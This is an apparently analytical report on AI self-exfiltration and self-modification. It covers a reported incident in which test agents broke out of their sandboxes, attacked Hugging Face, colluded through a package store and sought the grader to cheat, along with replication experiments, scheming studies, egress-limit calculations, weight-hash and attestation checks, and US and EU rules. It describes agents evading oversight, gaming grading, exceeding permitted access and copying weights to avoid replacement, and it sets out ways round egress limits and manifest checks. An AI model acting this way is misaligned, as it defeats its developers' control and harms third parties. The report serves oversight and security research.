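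OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would explain how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors the run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

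The proposal also sets out who may stop a run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A different staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research team or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

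The rule that reviewers must inspect the training data could catch the faulty filter from the earlier example, but only if they compare the share of refusals with that in the original dataset. Nobody can read all 190,000 remaining examples. In a random sample of 500, a reviewer would expect about 15 refusals from the original dataset and one or two from the filtered one. A reviewer who only checked the sample for errors would miss this difference, because all 500 examples would be good. OpenAI also suggests using agents to clean the data, and those agents would need to make the same comparison.

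The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and leave out internal and external deployment. That is a considerable gap for this channel, because an agent editing a data script is deployed internally. Other rules may fill part of this gap. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and monitored all internal deployments that use tools. Such a review examines whether the model is safe to use, so a safety case for the successor would still have to list which agents worked on it, what they changed and who checked those changes.

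The strength of a veto also depends on who holds it, and everyone on OpenAI's list works for the company that benefits from the run. thezvi would add board members and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. He would also count a blocked attempt as a misalignment incident. This seems especially useful for training access. An agent that tries and fails to launch an unauthorised run has changed nothing, but its developer has learned something important about the model before using it on the next one.

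InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since made a broader proposal, under which companies would prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. A capability threshold would also miss many of the changes that matter here, since a model can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming more capable.

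### What full closure would cost

To close this channel completely, a developer would have to keep agents away from training code, data, rewards, grading and the choice of checkpoints, for every model that might matter. Agents could still do literature searches and some general office work, but the developer would lose most of the speed it uses agents to gain.

OpenAI's experience in the summer gives a rough idea of the effects of much milder restrictions. On July 20 it temporarily shut down the service that ran code for training, then brought it back with tighter limits. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The tighter limits caused only part of this drop, because OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to frontier research,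 and extra computation equal to an estimated 20% of the model use that OpenAI monitors.

Restricting a single model turned out to be much less disruptive. In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, so total use in the jobs OpenAI analysed dropped by only about 2%. This is encouraging for developers that want stricter permissions for their strongest model, but it also means that some of the research moves to models with looser permissions.

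A developer could probably remove agents' direct access to the most sensitive checkpoints without losing much. Few research tasks require an agent to overwrite its own weights or choose which copy is served, and people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Indirect influence is harder to remove, because agents are used to write the code and prepare the data. A developer can check that work and keep the final decision, but checking takes time, and it will take more as agents produce more.

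Competition makes the delay harder to accept. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its later pause in training harmed its competitive position, and complained that it couldn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. He did so the same weekend that OpenAI published figures on how much its agents had sped up its research.

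## Copying the weights out of the developer's systems

An agent with research permissions still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can cancel its jobs or switch it off. Self-exfiltration would put a copy of the weights on an outside machine, where the developer could do neither. Whoever controlled that machine, possibly the model itself, could then train the copy without anyone's approval. No developer is known to have lost a frontier model this way.

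### What "escape" can mean

People say that an AI system has "escaped" in three different situations. In the mildest, an agent leaves its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer where its commands run, and reaches machines or networks that its developer meant to keep off-limits. The weights stay where they were, and the agent stops when the developer stops the model.

An agent might instead run an unapproved copy inside the developer's network. It would have to get another server there to load the weights and answer requests, outside the monitoring that covers approved copies. A limit on outbound data doesn't prevent this, because no data leave the network. The developer can still shut the copy down once it finds it.

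In the most serious case, a complete copy of the weights reaches an outside machine, and the developer can no longer stop the model by switching off its own servers.

The program that manages an agent's prompts, notes and tools could also move to an outside machine without the weights and keep sending requests to the developer's model with a stolen API key. This would look much like an escaped model, but the developer could stop it by cancelling the key.

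### Why the weights are usually on another machine

A typical agent depends on three programs. The first runs on a server with GPUs, holds the weights in memory and generates text. The second sends it the conversation so far, reads the reply and passes any command to the third, a sandbox, which runs the command and returns the output. Only text passes between the sandbox and the server that holds the weights.

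The main reason for this arrangement is cost. A sandbox can run on a small share of an ordinary processor, while a large model needs many GPUs, so thousands of agents share the same model servers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a set of security tests in July. Giving each of 10,000 agents its own copy of a two-terabyte model would take about 250,000 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

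The arrangement also makes the weights safer. Even an agent with full administrative control of its sandbox can't copy the weights from that machine, because they aren't stored there. Some agents in OpenAI's tests ran into a similar limit when they set out to remove a forbidden answer from their records. They could delete log files in the sandbox, but they concluded that the conversation the model was reading was stored somewhere else.

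Separate machines can still share a network, and an agent that takes over one shared service may be able to work its way towards the storage that holds the checkpoints.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. On July 8, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used Artifactory to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

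METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

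On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used them along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to begin running commands on its servers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) counts 41 affected servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

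The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary cause of the incident, whereas METR found that most agents were more interested in how the grader worked. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agents were trying to copy their weights.

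The attack on OpenAI's own network went further on July 19, when agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The agents used the keys to regain administrator access, then took control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in a storage service. A security alert that day started the investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.

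This was a very large sandbox escape. It is less clear whether the agents also ran unapproved copies of a model. OpenAI's responders shut down six "pods" that the agents had created, but a pod is just a group of programs running together on a cluster, which could be a small script or a language model. OpenAI doesn't report that any of these pods ran a copy of a model.

### Whether any weights moved

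OpenAI reports no theft of weights, but it doesn't expressly rule one out. According to its technical report, agents moved a good deal of other data. For example, they sent one of OpenAI's signing keys to an outside site and brought a private 731 MB test dataset into OpenAI's sandboxes. A two-terabyte model would be over 2,700 times as large as that dataset, so transferring it should show up in network records, but the report doesn't describe a search for such a transfer.

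METR's investigation can't settle the question either, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out the extent of the security breach and everything after July 13. That excluded the events of July 19, when the agents had the most control over OpenAI's network. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether those findings included the safety of the weights.

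By July 23, OpenAI had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights. It later moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. On July 29, it found another checkpoint from the same family, still in light use, and shut that down too. Finding this checkpoint took six more days even though nobody had hidden it, so finding an unapproved copy could well have taken longer.

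The weights probably stayed in OpenAI's systems. The agents had little use for them, and nothing published suggests that the agents reached the servers where the model ran. OpenAI could make this much more certain by stating directly that no weights left and describing the records it checked.

### Leike's argument from 2023

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that developers should treat self-exfiltration as a dangerous ability in its own right. His rule of thumb was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once it runs on someone else's servers, the developer has to ask the owner to stop it, and the owner may refuse or never reply. Leike also thought an exfiltration probably couldn't be reversed, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

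A model that can copy its weights out won't necessarily do so, but its developer has to rely on it not trying to. An employee or an outsider could also instruct an otherwise obedient model to copy itself out. Better security makes such a copy less likely, but Leike pointed out that any model that gets past strong security is also more capable, so it can do more harm outside.

Leike doubted that an escaped model could keep improving itself. Building a more capable model would take a great many GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning. If the escaped model had that skill, its original developer could use the same model with far more hardware, so the escaped copy would gradually fall behind. Leike thought the model might try to make itself smarter by fine-tuning, but he saw no clear way for it to succeed. It would also face the unsolved problem of ensuring that the new version kept its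 aims. He expected it to settle for something less ambitious, such as committing crimes to pay for its computing.

The PostTrainBench results support his doubt about general ability, but that doubt doesn't apply to narrower changes such as removing refusals. An outdated copy could also do harm for quite a while, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can still do so after its developer releases a better model, and many organisations are slow to fix their systems.

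### What would have to follow a successful copy

The copy would first need hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each, which in practice means four servers with eight GPUs each. PostTrainBench assumes a price of $2.50 to $3 an hour per GPU, so 32 GPUs would cost $80 to $96 an hour, or about $58,000 to $70,000 a month. The model would need a steady income or somebody else's account, and the owner of that account would eventually see the bill.

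The model would also need a working server to run the copied weights. The weights are useless without a description of the network's structure, the software that splits text into tokens, and a program that runs the calculations across many GPUs. An open-weight model comes with most of this, but a closed developer may use private software or chips that nobody outside can rent. If the stored file is encrypted, the model also needs the key. Because the copy isn't running yet, the original has to do all this work while it is still on the developer's servers, where the developer can stop it.

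Training the copy would come last. For the same trillion-weight model, training an adapter that added 0.6% more weights would need about 2.1 terabytes of memory in total, not counting activations. That fits on the same 32 GPUs if they stop serving the model for a while. Training all the weights would take 200 GPUs.

### Palisade's replication tests

Palisade Research, a security research group, tested whether agents could set up a running copy of a model on a computer they had hacked. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the agent had to break into the computer over a network, install the necessary software, transfer a set of weights and start the new copy. The copy could then attack another computer. Agents succeeded on all three types of target, each of which had different security flaws.

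The success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Closed models such as Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install those of Qwen, an open-weight model. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% this way. The result shows that Opus 4.6 can hack a weakly defended computer and get a language model running there, but provides no evidence that it could obtain its own weights or get them past an egress limit.

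The Qwen agents did copy their own weights. In one run, an agent on the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes for each successful hop. This wasn't self-exfiltration in the strict sense, because Qwen's developer had already released the weights publicly.

Palisade instructed the agents to replicate and told them which machines to attack, but not what vulnerabilities those machines had. The targets had weak defences. Outside a test, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with large enough GPUs on its own. This setup makes sense for measuring whether a model can replicate, but it can't show whether a model would try to without being told.

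Palisade also built a simulator that combines the measured success rates and times. With unlimited targets, the simulated number of copies for Opus reached 13,000 in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The result is also hard to apply to a closed frontier model, because the copies that Opus started were Qwen models, which may be worse at hacking than Opus. Opus's own weights would probably take much longer to transfer than Qwen's 54 GB, and few hacked computers could run them.

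### Whether models would try

Models have tried to copy their own weights in staged tests. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models a strong goal and let them discover that a replacement with different aims was coming. Some responded by copying a file that they took to be their own weights. The researchers designed the situation to make copying attractive and easy, so the test shows that a model can come up with the idea, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work.

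The Hugging Face agents had a great deal of freedom and showed other priorities. METR classified why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of these, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared equipment or credentials. METR used an AI system to classify the reasons and had no time to check its work closely.

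Some agents were willing to end their own runs, and carried out experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own task because the results would help the others. An agent near the end of its budget passed its notes to a newer one on the same task with far more budget. When thousands of copies of a model are already running, passing on notes is a much easier way to continue the work than stealing weights. But ending a run leaves the weights untouched, so an agent's willingness to do so doesn't show how the same model would react to a plan to delete its weights. The 66 agents that collected access for general use are more worrying, since an agent with that habit might take weights just because they could be useful.

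A model's idea of what it is may also matter. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Each version learned one answer, such as its weights, its goal or the running process, from examples that contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then counted how often the models approved various proposals. One was a maintainer's offer to copy the model's whole deployment to a separate environment, where the copy would bring no practical benefit.

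| What "I" refers to | Approved a copy of itself | Approved a copy of an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, no added training | 15% | 0% |
| The weights | 53% | 29% |
| The model family | 42% | 19% |
| The goal | 43% | 16% |
| The preferences | 45% | 25% |
| The running process | 24% | 13% |

Hao and Ho see the beginnings of self-propagation in these results. The training raised approval, but much of the increase wasn't specific to the model itself. Among models trained to identify with their weights, approval of a copy of themselves rose by 38 points and approval of a copy of an unrelated model rose by 29, a difference of 9 points. For the other versions that could exist in several places, the difference was between 5 and 12 points.

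Models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace their checkpoint and delete every copy of it. But they approved shutting down the current deployment while an identical one continued elsewhere 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. Such a model would have a reason to keep a copy of its weights somewhere safe, but also a reason not to retrain that copy, because it had been trained to see different weights as a different individual. A model that identified with its goal might accept new weights as long as they served the same goal.

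The results were similar when the models chose how to set up a more capable successor. The original models set it up to follow the operator in 96% of answers. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

These results are all answers to multiple-choice questions. The models had no tools and no access to their weights, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model that approves when a maintainer offers to copy its weights may never try to copy them itself. The study does show that a developer can shift such answers unintentionally, just by training a model on a description of what the model is.

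### How long it takes to move the weights

If a model did try, the size of its weights would slow it down. Sending a file of S bytes at B bits per second takes

time = 8S / B

seconds, because each byte has eight bits. For one terabyte at one gigabit per second, this is 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second it is about 93 days.

| Size of the weights | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
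|---|---|---|---|
| 54 GB (Qwen3.6-27B) | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours | 5 days |
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 185 days |

An egress limit slows the transfer of the weights, which gives the developer time to notice and stop it. How low the limit has to be depends on how quickly the developer reacts. In July, about eleven and a half days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack. To keep a two-terabyte file from getting out in that time, total outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 16 Mbit/s.

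Faster detection allows a looser limit. Since the incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting dangerous behaviour, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. In that hour, a connection running at one gigabit per second could move 450 GB, which is less than a quarter of a two-terabyte model but more than eight times the size of Qwen3.6-27B.

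The limit has to apply to the whole network, because 1,200 agents sending one megabit per second each could together move a terabyte in under two hours. Compression also weakens the limit. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the file size and transfer time to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. And if the model consists of a public open-weight model plus a private adapter, the AI only has to copy out the adapter, which may take minutes even on a slow connection.

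A commercial service also has to send its answers to customers. At about four bytes per token, a service producing a million tokens a second sends out 32 Mbit/s of text, twice the limit calculated above. A simple limit on bytes applies equally to answers and to pieces of the weights. A large provider would therefore need separate limits for different servers and routes, and strict checks when it moves weights between data centres for legitimate reasons.

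Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold model weights. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had already compromised many of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed. It also requires a second person's approval for some kinds of access to the weights.

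### Security levels and training without the internet

Egress limits are one part of protecting weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
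| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' hacking units in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote these levels with human thieves in mind, and a model doesn't closely match any of them. An agent starts with some access, as an insider does. The July agents also found previously unknown flaws, worked around the clock and shared every discovery, which few criminal groups could do on that scale. Level 3 therefore looks like a minimum for a developer whose agents work near its weights. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

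RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems. OpenAI did this for the research model after the incident, when it removed the copies from their original locations.

OpenAI has since gone further by cutting off internet access while it trains its frontier models. OpenAI says the breach behind its latest training pause happened on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Some press reports instead link the pause to incidents in the summer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI restarted training on October 1 with the new restriction in place. Agents still learn to use browsers and other software, but on a stored collection of web pages that OpenAI calls an "offline world". They can communicate only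 with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

If the separation works, an agent in training has no route for sending weights out, however fast the connection. But the July sandboxes also had no direct internet access, and agents got out through a service that did. OpenAI's technical report now rules out such indirect routes for high-risk work. The company also had its own agents attack the new set-up, and they found ways out of the virtual machines and a hidden way to pass messages through a shared processor. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for models' attempts to collaborate.

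Training offline protects the weights only during training and most evaluation. Customers pay for agents that can use live websites, so the finished model has to run on servers that exchange data with the outside world. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

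## Checks on computing power, model identity and internal use

Whichever channel a model uses, a computer has to train the changed copy, and a server has to load that copy before it can do anything. The hardware's owner can monitor the training, and the server's operator can check what is loaded. Laws and company policies cover some of what neither of them sees.

### What a cloud provider knows

A company that rents out GPUs knows who pays, which machines the customer has rented and for how long. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data enters and leaves them. Customers expect privacy, so the company doesn't normally look inside a machine's memory and can't easily tell whether someone is training a language model, serving one or running a physics simulation.

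Large training runs are easier to recognise than small ones. Thousands of GPUs exchange gradients at regular intervals, which produces a steady rhythm in network traffic and power use. A job on one GPU exchanges nothing with other machines, so it produces no such pattern in network traffic.

Cloud providers set most of their identity checks themselves. A new customer usually needs an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Large providers often start new accounts with a limit of zero on their strongest GPUs, so customers have to request an increase. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented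 enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Its successor, SB 53, puts its duties on AI developers rather than cloud providers, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as less strict.

Like customer screening at a fine-tuning service, even a strict identity check identifies only the customer, not the program sending the request, so an agent using its employer's account would pass.

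### Why size matters so much

Rules about computing power usually start at a very large number of arithmetic operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. An H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The time needed to reach the threshold is

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours.

That would use about 29,000 GPUs for 100 days and cost about $170 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. No provider could rent out that much hardware without knowing the customer well. Each agent in PostTrainBench had ten GPU-hours, about one seven-millionth as much, and its run cost around $30.

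A threshold low enough to catch such a job would also cover a huge number of students, hobbyists and small companies. As with fine-tuning services, the customer is more likely to notice. An alert on the first GPU that a maintenance agent's account rents would probably catch more than any report to a government. Such an alert wouldn't help a company whose agents train models every day.

### Fingerprinting a weight file

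An operator that can't catch every training job can still control which weights its servers load. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the entire contents of a file. One common hash, SHA-256, gives a code of 256 bits whatever the size of the file. The check works like this:

1. When a model passes its tests and someone approves it, a program computes h₀ = H(approved file) and records the result.
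2. Each time a server is about to load a model, it computes h₁ = H(file it has read).
3. If h₁ = h₀, the server loads the model. Otherwise it refuses and sends an alert.

Changing a single weight out of 27 billion gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The check is also quick. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a 54 GB file takes 27 seconds and hashing a two-terabyte one takes about 17 minutes, or less if several machines share the work.

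In Irregular's experiment, this check could have stopped the retrained Qwen model from going into service. The agent would still have trained the model, but the server would have refused to run it because its hash wasn't on the approved list. This assumes that the agent's account couldn't edit the server software or that list, but Irregular had given the agent very broad permissions.

The hash check has to cover everything that determines the model's behaviour. A server using a LoRA adapter computes W₀x + BAx, so someone can change BA without changing the file containing W₀, and a check of that file alone would still pass. The operator therefore needs a manifest that lists each approved file with its hash, including any adapter, the tokenizer and the settings. The server should refuse to load anything not on the list, because otherwise a new adapter could load beside an approved model.

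A check made when the weights are loaded does not detect later changes in memory. Some servers can swap adapters or accept new weights without restarting, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where the weights change with every update. An operator serving a fixed model can switch this function off. If the operator needs the function, the server has to repeat the check at each swap.

### Signatures and hardware attestation

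An agent that can edit the manifest can add its new model's hash. Digital signatures prevent this. The person or system responsible for releases signs the manifest with a private key. The server holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. An agent with full control of the storage could still replace the files, but it couldn't make the server accept them.

The private key then needs protection. In July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with signing keys they found in a package store. A key for approving models should stay inside a separate device that signs on request and never reveals the key. A person should confirm each request, because an agent with permission to request signatures automatically could approve itself.

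Signature checks also depend on the server running the verification program. Hardware attestation lets another computer check that it does. A processor that supports attestation contains a private key from the manufacturer. As the server starts, the processor hashes the software the server loads. The other computer sends the processor a random number, and the processor returns a signed statement containing that number and the hashes. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement. If the hashes match the approved software, the other computer releases the key that decrypts the weights.

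Attestation of the server software doesn't by itself identify the model. The attested software also has to hash the weights and adapters, and either reject any that don't match the expected hashes or include the result in its attestation statement.

### What a match can and can't show

With all these parts in place, an operator can establish that the served copy is the one somebody approved, but not that it should have been approved. In the earlier example of the filtered dataset, the successor that had lost most of its refusals would pass every check, because its developer had approved it without noticing the loss.

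The operator also cannot rule out that a changed copy exists elsewhere. An agent that trains a copy on a rented GPU can run it with ordinary software that doesn't check for a signature. An inventory of known copies helps a little, but it can be incomplete. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI at first overlooked a checkpoint.

The method suits models that change rarely. MetaClaw can update its agent every night, so a person would have to approve a new manifest each day. Its users would probably automate the approval, so a signature would show only that the usual program had made the update.

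Some of these checks are already in use. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, so customers can check that a download is genuine. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. A device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has publicly logged. Apple built this for privacy, but the same mechanism could identify a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to offer customers similar proof of which checkpoint is answering them. They may well check hashes internally, since this is standard for software releases.

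### The three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier AI. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, which the other two follow.

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious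 injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The company must publish a report before it releases a new or substantially modified model, but not for a model it keeps internal. Its own framework sets out when a modification is substantial, so a small adapter that removes refusals might not count.

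The incident-reporting requirement is narrower than the rules on weight security suggest. Unauthorised access to model weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control. If a model copied itself to an outside server and retrained the copy there, the developer would not have to report it under either heading until someone was injured or killed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

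Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't require any injury, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it. The category might include an agent that secretly retrained itself and hid the records. It probably wouldn't include Irregular's agent, which had permission to use the tools and no apparent reason to hide anything. It's arguable whether it would include the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a hacking test but had gone well beyond it.

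A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. An Assembly text of its 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of an incident and the same duties on weights and internal use, but shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version that counted "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident if the escape gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that version, which would have covered self-exfiltration even if no one had been injured.

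Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework duty starts a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of an incident and sets a 72-hour deadline.

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls, and can't have a financial interest in the company. This may be the most useful provision in the three laws for overseeing internal agents, because an outsider would check whether the company does what it promised in its framework. But if the framework doesn't mention agents that can write to checkpoints, the auditor may have no promise about them to check.

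None of these laws does much about open-weight agents on private servers. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a 27-billion-weight model would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 617 trillion tokens, many times what developers have reported using. A company that fine-tunes a larger open model probably doesn't become a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intended to use.

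### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow the code of practice or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. The code's security rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

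The code explicitly counts self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines self-exfiltration and ordinary theft together, as access to or transfer of a model's weights from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. If a model's involvement leads to a serious breach, the developer must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of that involvement, even if nobody has been injured. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The category also includes cyberattacks, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would seem to qualify.

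The code's rules for protecting weights are more specific than those in the American laws. A developer keeps a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, decrypts them only into temporary memory, and uses attested hardware "as appropriate". The code lists AI models among possible insider threats and calls for sandboxes to guard against self-exfiltration, as well as checks of training data for tampering. Such a check could catch an agent's edit to a training dataset if the reviewer knew what to look for.

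A developer can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than at least one open-weight model. That exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model, but it makes less sense for an agent that wants a copy of itself.

On internal use, the code calls for a report on how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. Regulators would learn a good deal from this about which agents work on their successors. However, the full report is due only around the time the model goes on sale, when the model may already have spent months doing internal research. The code's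 duties to assess and reduce risk apply earlier, during development.

Self-modification gets less attention than self-exfiltration. The code lists self-improvement as a source of risk and includes it under loss of control, but the developer doesn't have to file an incident report if a model changes its own weights without a breach or serious harm. The developer might still have to update its report on the model if the change undermined its case that the risks were acceptable.

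| Rule | In force | First incident report | Self-exfiltration | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Not named; weight exfiltration counts if it causes death or injury | Not named; unauthorised weight modification counts if it causes death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
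| EU code (voluntary) | Act's rules from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Named | Self-improvement named as a risk, with no incident report of its own |

The American laws also have the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger, and the EU code allows only two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Company thresholds for AI research

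The laws largely let developers decide which abilities require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all set thresholds for AI research, based on how much a model can contribute to a research programme.

| Framework | Research capability | Safeguard it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025: High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
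| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security in line with RAND's level 3 |
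| Google DeepMind: automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Security in line with RAND's level 4 |
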